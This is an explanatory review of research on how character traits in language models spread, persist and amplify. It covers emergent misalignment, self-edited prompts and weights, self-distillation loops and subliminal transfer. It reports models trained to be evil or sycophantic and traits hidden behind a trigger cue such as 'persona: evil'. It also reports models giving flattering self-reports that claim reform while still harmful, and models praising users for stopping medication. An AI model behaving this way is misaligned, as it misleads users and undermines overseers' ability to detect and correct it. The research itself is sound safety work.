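If a model's character shapes many of its behaviours, training that character in one subject should change behaviour in others. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, using two models with 8 and 14 billion weights. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance in an evil, a sycophantic or a fact-inventing character, producing 6,000 answers for each combination of character and subject. Models fine-tuned on one subject also showed the trained character in the others. The effect was strong for the sycophantic and fact-inventing characters and weaker for the evil one.

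As a comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models on answers that were wrong but not written in character. These models showed almost no malice and did worse on a general knowledge test, while the evil models kept their scores. The gap in malice isn't surprising, since malicious answers should teach malice better than mistaken ones. But the preserved scores suggest that the evil training changed the models' dispositions without causing general damage.

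Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, put numbers on the spread. They fine-tuned five models to be unsafe or sycophantic in one subject, such as medical advice, and counted how often the trait appeared there and in subjects missing from the training data, such as DIY. They converted each rate with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which turns 16% into −1, 50% into 0 and 84% into 1. A straight line then fitted well:

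Φ⁻¹(rate in untrained subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in trained subject)

If β is 0.5, a one-unit rise in the trained subject, such as from 50% to 84%, goes with a half-unit rise in another subject, such as from 20% to 37%. In all 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, a single line for all five models explained at least 90% of the variation. Sycophancy was about as common in the new subjects as in the trained one. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were good for sycophancy (median R² of 0.94) and weaker for unsafe advice (0.67).

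A shared character would produce these results, but they don't prove that there is one. Nearly all the subjects involve giving advice, so the models may have learned only a way of giving advice. Even so, the changes spread more widely than in the PEACH trial, where people who worked on extraversion became more sociable but no more assertive.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A model has no body, so evidence about craving, withdrawal and tiredness should not help predict whether it will return to an old behaviour. In a group of people, the relapse curve drops early because the most vulnerable relapse first. That explanation doesn't apply to a single model, but something similar could happen if a change is weaker on some kinds of question than on others and later training removes the weak parts first.

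A language model does not change between training runs. A chatbot that gives candid answers to a million users is no more candid afterwards unless a developer trains it on those conversations. A model therefore cannot form habits through daily repetition, as people do, or show the spontaneous recovery seen in Pavlov's dogs, whose extinguished responses returned after a rest.

Developers can copy a model exactly or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did in about a day after the flattering update. This makes identity and other people's expectations weaker predictors for models than for people. A student known for organising outings would disappoint her friends if she stopped. A restored model keeps nothing from the version it replaced. Human writing may also be a poor guide, since Marks and colleagues point out that few fictional characters are comfortable with being modified or have to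 coordinate with many copies of themselves. Copying greatly helps researchers, though, because they can train two identical copies differently and avoid the self-selection that weakens many studies of people.

Change can also be very fast. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, made GPT-4o favour risky options with only 500 multiple-choice questions. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, then on 800 right ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness was 0.71 after the wrong answers and 0.43 after the right ones. The largest model recovered best, with its score falling from 0.80 to 0.18. Length of practice is a much weaker predictor when change is this quick.

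A lasting change of surroundings is the predictor with the best human evidence, but it may not mean the same thing for a language model. During a conversation, a model's surroundings are its prompt. During training, they include a grader, the person or program whose scores decide which answers become more likely. Hurricane Katrina changed the opportunities and company of the ex-prisoners it displaced, but a grader's scores lead directly to changes in the model's weights. The hurricane study therefore can't show how much a grader can change a model.

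Prompts resemble human settings more closely, because behaviour learned under one prompt may not appear under another. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained 120 models, using 15 system prompts, two base models and four behaviours, one of which was mentioning goblins. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. Behaviour learned under a prompt that moved it little, such as "You are a helpful assistant", tended to spread to other prompts, while behaviour learned under a prompt that moved it far tended to stay confined to that prompt. The correlation between this distance and how narrowly the behaviour was confined was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

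A new prompt doesn't necessarily undo what a model learned in training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. A trained trait can also stay hidden. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 examples in which a cue such as "persona: evil" came before a malicious answer, and on 500 ordinary examples without the cue. The models behaved normally until the cue appeared, so a test without it would have missed the trait.

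### Can a model report its own dispositions?

Self-reports were a weakness of the human trials, and they may be even less reliable for models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured behaviour on nine evaluations covering areas such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. It tested six small to mid-sized models and three leading ones, the latter with and without extra reasoning. The sycophancy evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushed back. The researchers then asked the model to predict those rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean that the model had correctly identified the subjects in which it was more and less likely to give in.

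| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, given the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
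| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI in general. Saying "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates models gave for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. The leading models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

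Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach self-knowledge by fine-tuning four models on records of their own answers. Each model had to predict how much more often it endorsed a statement when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93, but the training also shifted that behaviour by 0.27. Gemma-4-31B's behaviour shifted by only 0.05. Weekly questionnaires may have nudged people towards their goals in a similar way. Because training on self-descriptions can change a model's behaviour, researchers have to measure that behaviour again after any such training.

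Other experiments are more encouraging. Betley and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options, using questions that never mentioned risk. When asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless" 97% of the time. A model trained to choose the cautious options always answered "cautious". Not all of this was self-knowledge, because the risk-seeking model also tended to describe a user's friend as risk-seeking. Extra training on how other people choose almost removed that error.

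In the trivia experiment, models' ratings of their own harmfulness also followed their behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 models. But after the corrective training, the smaller models described themselves as largely reformed while still giving harmful answers. The test exaggerates this gap somewhat, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the worst of ten replies to each prompt. Even so, a model's report that a change has worked or worn off is not enough to show that it has.

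These findings are probably compatible. A model may detect a large, recent shift in one direction but be unable to predict which of many ordinary situations it is likely to misbehave in. It may also contain information that simple questions don't bring out. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes a small trained add-on that got fine-tuned models to describe a hidden behaviour in all seven test cases. An earlier method missed some hidden behaviours and reported wrong ones.

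Personality questionnaires are a poor substitute for watching what models do. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models reported stable traits, but these rarely predicted their behaviour in tasks. One reason, according to *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), is that the items reveal what they measure and models then give the socially desirable answer. The best tests of persistence therefore score a model's behaviour and treat its statements about itself as a separate outcome.

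### Five predictions

The human evidence suggests five predictions about models. Some rest on firmer findings than others, and the differences above could make any of them wrong. The last column gives, for each prediction, a result that would count against it.

| Prediction for models | Human finding behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted behaviour outlasts declared intention | Students who completed challenges changed more than those who only accepted them | Training on statements of a trait lasts as well as training on examples of it in action |
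| Old dispositions remain and return in old settings | Extinguished responses return when an animal goes back to the original setting | The old behaviour stays away under the original prompts and is no easier to retrain than a new one |
| Change fades early, then levels off | Most smokers who relapse do so soon after quitting | The trait fades at a constant rate, grows, or holds steady and then collapses |
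| The selecting environment outweighs the wish | Displaced ex-prisoners returned to prison less often, whether or not they had wanted to move | A model keeps moving towards its stated target while a grader rewards something else |
| The attributed reason matters | Tasks for emotional stability helped only students who had chosen to work on it | The same answers leave the same dispositions whatever reason the training gives for them |

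## What do models change when they are allowed to rewrite themselves?

Rewriting its own system prompt leaves a model more choice than the other ways it can shape itself. Stroganov ran 54 trials of this kind, testing six models three times under each of three instructions: "happiness", "improvement" and "freedom", which set no goal.

Every run began with an empty prompt. After testing a draft in conversation with a copy of itself, the model could adopt the draft, discard it and try again, or declare that it had finished. When it adopted a draft, it left a note for the next round about what it had changed and why.

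### When do models stop?

Both Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, after about three revisions on average. GPT-4o did so in one of nine runs. The first three columns below show the number of runs in which each model stopped on its own.

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Drafts discarded | Test conversations per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 71.6% | 14.1 |
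| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 15.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3.6% | 2.8 |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instruction. The results for the Claude models and GPT-4o fit that conclusion, but Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 always stopped when they had no goal and stopped in only one of six runs when told to become better. Each cell has three runs, so one different result would change a rate by 33 percentage points.

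The models that discarded the most drafts also stopped most reliably, perhaps because they judged their drafts by a standard that it was possible to fail. But Gemini-3 Pro discarded 44% of its drafts and rarely stopped, which doesn't fit this explanation.

Each run ended when the model declared that it needed no more changes. This declaration doesn't show that the changes would persist, because we don't know whether the same model would have left its prompt alone if asked again.

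### Did the revisions improve anything?

Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's improvement runs by hand to 101 revisions to see whether the model would eventually stop, but it did not. The prompt settled at 200 to 300 words, but in a typical revision about 30% of its distinct words were new. Revision 50 kept the same eight sections and swapped adjectives, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic". GPT-4o described it as a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 once added "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward".

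Stroganov then checked a sample of revisions from the improvement runs. The model answered one of its own test questions twice, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. A judge picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each, then judged the pair again in the opposite order. A verdict counted only if the judge chose the same answer both times. This check leaves out Gemini-3 Pro because its provider had withdrawn it.

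| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Across all 76 comparisons, the new prompt did better in 18 and the old one in 16. GPT-5.1's revisions made its answers worse more often than better, apparently because its prompts grew longer and its answers wordier.

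The Claude models' good results come mostly from their first revision, which replaced an empty prompt. They made only three later revisions in total, and of the six comparisons testing these, two showed improvement, two showed decline and two were unclear. Across the five models, a first prompt did better than no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons and worse in 5.

GPT-4o's row needs some caution because GPT-4o judged prompts it had written itself. If it had picked at random, its two verdicts would have agreed about half the time. They never agreed, so it chose by position in all 20 comparisons. A judge that chooses by position could miss a small improvement, though it would probably notice a large one. An independent judge would give a clearer answer.

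The models also had poor grounds for their confidence. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so one good conversation is weak evidence of improvement. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and declarations from the improvement runs and found none that considered whether an apparent gain might be due to chance. Baranski and colleagues found something similar in people, who believed they had changed more than their own ratings showed.

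### Which values stayed the same?

The wording of the prompts changed much more than the values in them. Stroganov used a language model to pick out the values in the first and last prompt of every run. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in most runs of all six models, from the first revision on.

A separate check searched every revision for words connected with honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and found less stability. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of these four groups disappeared from the prompt at some point. The Claude models lost such words by shortening the prompt. In one happiness run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut a 371-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Pro kept dropping some value words and adding others.

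The study's main limit is that it measures the wording of the prompts and, apart from the blind comparisons, doesn't test what the models do. A missing word doesn't prove a missing value, since a model may be just as helpful without an instruction to help. A model also may not act on a word that survives 101 revisions. Nobody checked, for example, whether a model with "honesty" in its prompt told fewer lies.

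The values may also have recurred because the model already had them. Its weights never changed, so the same model wrote revisions 1 and 101. Stroganov tested this explanation by asking five of the models about their values with no system prompt and no revising. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than they resembled the other models' answers, although the margins were small for some. The stable core is therefore better evidence that trained dispositions persist than that self-made changes do.

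When the models were given freedom instead of a goal, an average of 91% of the prompts they wrote in a run contained words connected with helpfulness, and no model tried to become happier. These prompts also suggest that the models mostly preferred to be the assistants their developers had already trained them to be.

However, an assigned goal could change the content a great deal. Of the prompts written under the improvement instruction, 99% mentioned the user, compared with 31% of those written under the happiness instruction. In one happiness run, GPT-4o began by saying that it did not experience emotions in the human sense and ended up writing about finding "deep joy" in the "boundless dance of existence".

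### What happens when the prompt goes?

Deleting a self-written prompt undoes the change, but a prompt can also lose influence while it is still there. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a study in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The suggested reason is that the prompt becomes less relevant as the conversation grows. Long sessions can also weaken a model's usual assistant manner. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions and found that some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens strengthened the usual manner again in all of them.

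Removing a prompt may not undo everything if the model has saved memories in the meantime. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that called for careful answers, then replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers. The model talked to users and saved notes, and then Tallam restored the careful description but kept the notes. A second model scored how decisive the answers were. The score was 2.0 under the careful description, 7.0 under the decisive one and 5.4 after the restoration:

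share of the change remaining = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change remained, but the edited description may not have caused it. The users in those conversations rewarded speed and confidence, and Tallam did not test a model that kept the careful description throughout while talking to the same users. The test also used only five tasks. Deleting the notes as well should restore the original behaviour, because the weights had not changed.

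A developer can train the effect of a prompt into a model's weights so that it lasts without the prompt. In context distillation, a model without the prompt learns to match the behaviour of a model that has it. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) did this with medical and safety prompts in models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and got better results than an older form of the method. It measured accuracy on test questions, so it doesn't show how well a trait such as candour would transfer.

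### Writing the change into the weights

A model can also write the material used to change its own weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as a procedure that a system writes to modify itself so that its next version does better at a task. A self-edit usually consists of training examples, sometimes with training settings.

The best-known version is SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, used to teach a model the contents of short passages. It works like this:

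1. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes on what follows from it.
2. The program trains a separate copy of the model on each set.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program keeps the notes that produced the best copy, and trains the original model to write notes like those.

The reward therefore depends on how much the model learns from the notes, not on how well they are written. The researchers ran two rounds of this with 50 passages each, then tested the model on new passages. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage, after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

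| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's notes, before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's notes, after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the model's own notes helped more than training on the passage alone, which barely helped. After SEAL, the 7-billion-parameter model learned slightly better from its own notes than from those written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

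The gains were less durable when the edits came one after another. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, updated it after each, and retested it on the earlier ones. Its scores on the earlier passages fell gradually but did not collapse. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reports a harder test with 100 passages. A version of SEAL adapted for this test answered 13.7% of questions correctly just after learning each passage, but only 1.3% after all 100. A new method that also rewarded the model for remembering earlier passages raised the final figure to 20.5%. *STABLE* (2025) instead screens each self-written update to keep forgetting within a set limit.

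SEAL's original reward covered only the current passage, so it did not favour edits that preserved older knowledge. That fits the prediction that what a grader rewards matters more than the agent's aims. But findings about facts may not apply to traits, because notes on one passage rarely repeat the facts of another, while a flattering model may flatter in whatever it writes, including its next set of training examples.

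Fan and colleagues let models overwrite their own weights, and their experiment also offers evidence on how well models judge their own changes. Their largest model had better tests than the models in Stroganov's study, because it could run the old and new weights on the same problems with the same random choices. Before the model submitted an edit, the program also tested the edit on problems the model had not been able to use. The model withdrew its edit in five of eight such sessions and submitted one in the other three. Smaller models in the same family judged their edits much less well. One with 9 billion weights added random noise to itself and submitted the result, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

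The most successful edit fixed something like a bad habit of the original model, which sometimes reasoned in circles until it ran out of space. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The edited model finished more of its answers, and it doesn't need a prompt to keep doing so. But each session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether one edit would survive the next.

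### An AI leader with too little training

In May 2026, four agents in the AI Village, a project in which AI agents work together with little supervision, had to fine-tune their own leader. They quickly agreed on what it should be good at and what personality it should have, but their data fell far short of this plan. They trained a small model on a few dozen examples of good coordination.

According to AI Digest, which runs the project, the first leader spent its short term working out where to click on the screen and never found the tool for sending messages. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four agents, traced the failure to the form of the training data. The examples were coordination messages, but the job involved long instructions, tool descriptions and event logs. AI Digest's *[Temporary] Fine-tuned Leader* describes a later version that had learned what tool commands look like but not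 how to use them. It posted the commands in the chat, then sent an administrator the same request for help eight times in three minutes.

A human organiser then told the agents to use a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, which could already handle the Village's tools. The agents prompted it to act as the leader they wanted and trained it on its own answers, a simple form of context distillation. But the new leader kept writing placeholders where the group's goal should have been. The agents blamed the training until one of them noticed that nobody had told the model the goal. Adding one line to the system prompt raised its test score from 0.793 to 0.927 with no further training. The leader then assigned tasks and saw a small software project to completion.

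These accounts are summaries written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes. They include no comparison with a Kimi K2.6 that had not been fine-tuned but had the same leadership prompt, so it is hard to say how much of the leader's success came from the fine-tuning.

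## Does a trait survive when models keep training on their own outputs?

The agents in the AI Village trained their new leader on its own answers. A developer could repeat this, training each new model on the previous model's answers. Any flattery in the first model's answers might grow or fade with each cycle.

Roe and colleagues use "amplification" for a trait that grows, "decay" for one that declines, and "maintenance" for one that stays at roughly the same level. All three happen, depending on how the developer runs the loop.

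### Seven traits over many cycles

Besides sycophancy, misanthropy and gloom about Nvidia's shares, Roe and colleagues studied hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and gushing tone ("bliss"), and misalignment, here a habit of giving reckless financial advice. Their basic procedure had four steps:

1. They fine-tuned an original model on a small set of examples of the trait, which gave them the seed model.
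2. The seed model answered open-ended questions about work, health and everyday decisions.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. This was the model for cycle 1.
4. The cycle 1 model answered questions in its turn, another fresh copy trained on its answers, and so on.

Only text passes from one cycle to the next, because every model starts again from the original weights.

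GPT-4o-mini scored each model from 1 to 100 based on that model's answers to 12 test questions. A 15-point rise over the seed model counted as amplification only if it appeared in cycle 4 or later.

A trait that started at 40 and reached 58 in cycle 5 would meet the definition, but one that jumped to 60 in cycle 2 and was back at 45 by cycle 4 would not. The definition is lenient because a single high score in a late cycle is enough, which makes it more notable that so few runs met it.

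Most traits held steady or faded. Where one did grow, its growth depended on small details of the setup. In a model with 4 billion weights, the lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by cycle 6. More data made traits steadier but didn't strengthen them. Bliss stayed roughly level with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and with enough seed examples it lasted for 20 cycles.

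Chance probably explains some of the erratic results with little data. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a random set of 30 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, and the next model learns from that skewed set. With 1,000 answers, the share is typically off by less than 2 points.

Chance in the later cycles can't be the whole explanation, though. Roe and colleagues took settings in which a trait had grown and repeated them with new random choices:

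| Trait | Grew again with the same seed model | Grew again with a retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness (fresh copy each cycle) | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness (weights carried over) | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All traits and settings | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Hopelessness evidently tended to grow in some of the seed models, but the researchers could not produce another such model by repeating the same training procedure, because the trait appears too abruptly as seed examples are added. In one model, the hopelessness score passed 5 with 14 seed examples, 40 with 16 and 80 with 18. A slightly unlucky training run can therefore leave a seed model with no trait to pass on.

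The researchers also ran the loop on free-form documents, to imitate how AI-written text on the web ends up in the pretraining data of later models. They gave each model a neutral opening, such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and let it continue. They tested three traits (bliss, misalignment and gloom about Nvidia) in four models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The trait grew in 12 of 270 runs, or about 4%. In the largest model, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but held steady or faded with 50.

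### Why restarting from the original model matters

Traits grew reliably only in preference training. Roe and colleagues imagined a company that keeps updating one model on its users' preferences, with users always preferring the newest version's answers. In each cycle, the preferred answer came from the latest version and the rejected one from the original model. DPO then adjusted the latest version's weights, so the changes from earlier cycles stayed in place.

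In a model with 4 billion weights, the lucky and bliss traits grew under most settings, in some runs until they reached an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. The lucky trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model from two cycles earlier.

When the researchers instead restarted every cycle from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared. They tried to restore it by using 600 preference pairs per cycle and a learning rate that never fell, but the lucky score rose only a little and stopped rising after the second cycle.

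Restarting from the original model makes such a difference because it discards the gains from earlier cycles. As an invented example, suppose the original model scores 20 for luckiness and one cycle of preference training adds 10 points to whatever model it starts from. The score rises to 30, 40, 50 and so on if the weights carry over, but it reaches 30 every time if each cycle starts from the original model. The preference pairs train a model to be more like the newest model and less like the old one, and these changes can only accumulate if each cycle builds on the weights from the last.

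Carrying the weights over isn't enough by itself, however. Roe and colleagues also trained a single model on its own documents, cycle after cycle, without ever restarting it, and found no amplification. The reason is that a model has nothing to learn, on average, from an unselected sample of its own outputs. If 60% of its answers flatter, then about 60% of its training examples flatter too, which is what it already does. In symbols, write p(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y, and ∇ log p(y) for the change in the weights that would make y more likely. The average change, counting each answer as often as the model gives it, is:

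Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇ p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the pushes towards different answers cancel out. The cancellation is exact only at the start of each round of training, and a small sample will still shift the model in a random direction.

A trait therefore seems to need both a consistent push and weights that carry over between rounds to keep growing, but the push doesn't have to come from preference pairs. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) gave models the same small push in every round without such pairs. The models, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, drifted steadily towards unsafe behaviour, and the larger ones drifted further. When training went on long enough, their answers broke down.

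These results are evidence against the prediction that self-made changes fade early and then level off, at least for loops of this kind. People who relapse do not usually overshoot in the other direction first, and the human evidence gave no sign that a trait might keep growing until it ruined everything else.

### Growth usually makes the answers worse

In most of the runs where a trait grew, the model also wrote less sensibly. By the end of one supervised run, the lucky model scored close to the maximum for luckiness, but its answers were mostly emojis. A hopeless model with 70 billion weights got stuck apologising over and over. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, because a company would notice if its chatbot replied like this. The emoji answers also cast some doubt on the scores, since a judge that rates a string of emojis as extremely lucky is measuring something other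 than a disposition to be optimistic.

Preference training did less damage. Coherence scores mostly stayed high while the trait grew, and the answers became more varied at first. But the sentences got much shorter, and the more extreme settings severely damaged the model.

The safeguard is weakest for sycophancy, the trait that OpenAI had to remove from ChatGPT in April 2025. In the supervised runs where sycophancy grew, the answers became repetitive but stayed fluent. The models praised users as brave or inspiring for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, and never advised against it. Users may also prefer agreeable answers, and Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a natural candidate for growth under repeated preference training. They didn't include it in their preference experiments.

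### A love of owls, passed on through numbers

In the loops described so far, the trait appeared in the text each model learned from. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) removed it from the text and relied on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs have nothing to do with the trait. This effect seems to require that the two models started as copies, or near copies, of the same original.

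Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 90 examples of answers about owls, until it named the owl whenever someone asked it to choose an animal. This teacher model then continued 30,000 short sequences of random numbers, and a filter removed any continuation containing anything except digits, spaces and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy, generation 1, produced number sequences for generation 2, and so on to generation 10. They ran three such chains.

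They measured the trait in two ways. The simpler was to ask each model 20 questions that called for a choice of animal, three times each, and count the answers that mentioned owls. A human annotator checked 340 answers and agreed with the keyword count every time.

The other measure was an internal probe. As a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Vo and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of each question, in a teacher and in the original model, and averaged the difference. That gave them the direction in which learning to love owls had moved the teacher. A later model's score is the distance it has moved the same way:

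probe score = direction · (model's activations − original model's activations)

The dot product counts only movement along the direction. Each chain's direction came from the teachers of the other two chains, to avoid judging a chain by its own peculiarities.

| Model | Answers mentioning owls | Probe score, relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% | 71 to 80% |
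| Generation 10 | 21.1% | 56 to 58% |
| Original model | 0% | 0% |

The share of owl answers fell by 44 percentage points in the first step and by another 34 over the next nine. This resembles the early relapse and later levelling off that Jackson and colleagues found among smokers. But the training data changed only in the first step, from sentences about owls to numbers, and that switch may have caused much of the early loss. The later steps are a fairer test, and the decay slowed there too. On average, each generation kept 86% of its predecessor's rate up to generation 5, and 93% after that.

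Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would eventually disappear. The probe score fell by about 7% each time the number of generations doubled. If that continued, the score at generation 100 would still be 45% of the teacher's. The owl answers were too few and too erratic to extrapolate in the same way.

The trait was also more likely to survive in these chains because Vo and colleagues picked two of their three teachers partly for how much of their output passed the filter. They had prepared eight teachers that differed only in random seed, and all eight named the owl every time. Yet the filter let through 96.5% of the number sequences from one teacher and only 1.5% from another, because some teachers wrote words where numbers belonged. A chain that began with the worst teacher had only 444 training examples, and its first student barely picked up the trait. When the researchers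 cut a successful teacher's data to 444 examples, the first student's rate of naming the owl dropped from 37% to 4% on the set of questions used for that check. This fits the experiments by Roe and colleagues, in which a trait also needed enough data to pass to the next model.

### A trait can be present and not show

All the models in the chains trained under the default system prompt that comes with the original model. Vo and colleagues tested generation 10 with that prompt, with an empty one and with one that told the model it was ChatGPT:

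| System prompt during the test | Answers mentioning owls | Questions with a positive probe score |
|---|---|---|
| The usual default | 38 of 180 | All |
| Empty | 0 of 180 | All |
| "You are ChatGPT, a helpful assistant made by OpenAI" | 3 of 180 | All |

A tester who used only the empty prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone. The teachers still mentioned owls in 75 to 87% of their answers under that prompt, so the prompt itself doesn't stop models from talking about owls. The trait seems to have become tied to the conditions under which the later models learned it, much as a rat's extinguished fear can return when the rat goes back to the chamber where it learned the fear.

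A positive probe score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Vo and colleagues found that the generation 10 models also scored positive on a direction with no owl content. Under the empty prompt, the owl score was only about 30% of its usual size, so the trait was weaker inside the model as well as missing from its answers.

In a more convincing experiment, the researchers measured how a generation 10 model's activations differed from the original model's, and added that difference to the original's activations while it wrote. The original model, which had never trained on anything to do with owls, then mentioned them in 19% of its answers under the empty prompt. The generation 10 models had never mentioned owls under that prompt. The same procedure with a model from a chain that never received the trait produced no mentions of owls. So the later models' weights contained something that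 could produce the trait, but the empty prompt kept it from showing.

A test of persistence should therefore include the prompt used during training. The probe can't replace such tests, because building it requires a teacher with the trait, and a developer looking for an unknown trait wouldn't have one. Whether harmful traits behave like this harmless one is also an open question. In the empty-prompt condition, the annotator checked only 15 answers, so the keyword count could have missed a few indirectly expressed preferences.

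### What happens when a judge chooses the training data

Developers' selection of which of a model's answers to train it on can strengthen or weaken a trait. *Value Dynamics*, the write-up of a five-week research project, sets out a rule for predicting by how much.

The researcher first gave two models, with 4 and 7 billion weights, one of two traits: a preference for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative, and the model trained on the two the judge rated highest. The researcher then measured the trait on new prompts, using a scale from 0 to 1. The gambling score was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For code, the original model scored the fine-tuned model's descriptions of its own coding habits, so this measure did not test the code itself.

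The rule uses two measurements of the six answers, averaged over the prompts. Spread is the standard deviation of their trait scores. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and those scores. It is 1 if the judge always prefers more of the trait, −1 if it always prefers less, and 0 if its preferences are unrelated to the trait.

It takes a few steps to get from there to the next level of the trait:

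1. By the definition of a correlation, an answer that the judge rates one standard deviation above average will tend to exceed the average trait score by agreement × spread.
2. If the judge's ratings follow a bell curve, the best two of six lie about 0.95 standard deviations above average.
3. The kept answers should therefore exceed the average by about 0.95 × agreement × spread, or roughly agreement × spread.
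4. Fine-tuning makes the model answer like the examples it trains on, so the average of the kept answers becomes its next level.

The result is:

next level ≈ average of the six answers + spread × agreement

The factor of 0.95 that the simple form of the rule omits depends on how many answers the judge keeps. It would be about 1.27 if the judge kept only the best answer and 0.70 if it kept three. Because 0.95 is close to 1, omitting it causes less error in this design than it would in those.

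| Average | Spread | Agreement | Predicted next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | Any | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | −1 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |

In the first row, the judge moderately favours risky answers, and the model becomes more risk-seeking. In the second, all six answers are equally risky, so the judge's choice of which two to keep makes no difference, however strong its preferences are. In the last row, a judge that always prefers the safer answer halves the trait in one round.

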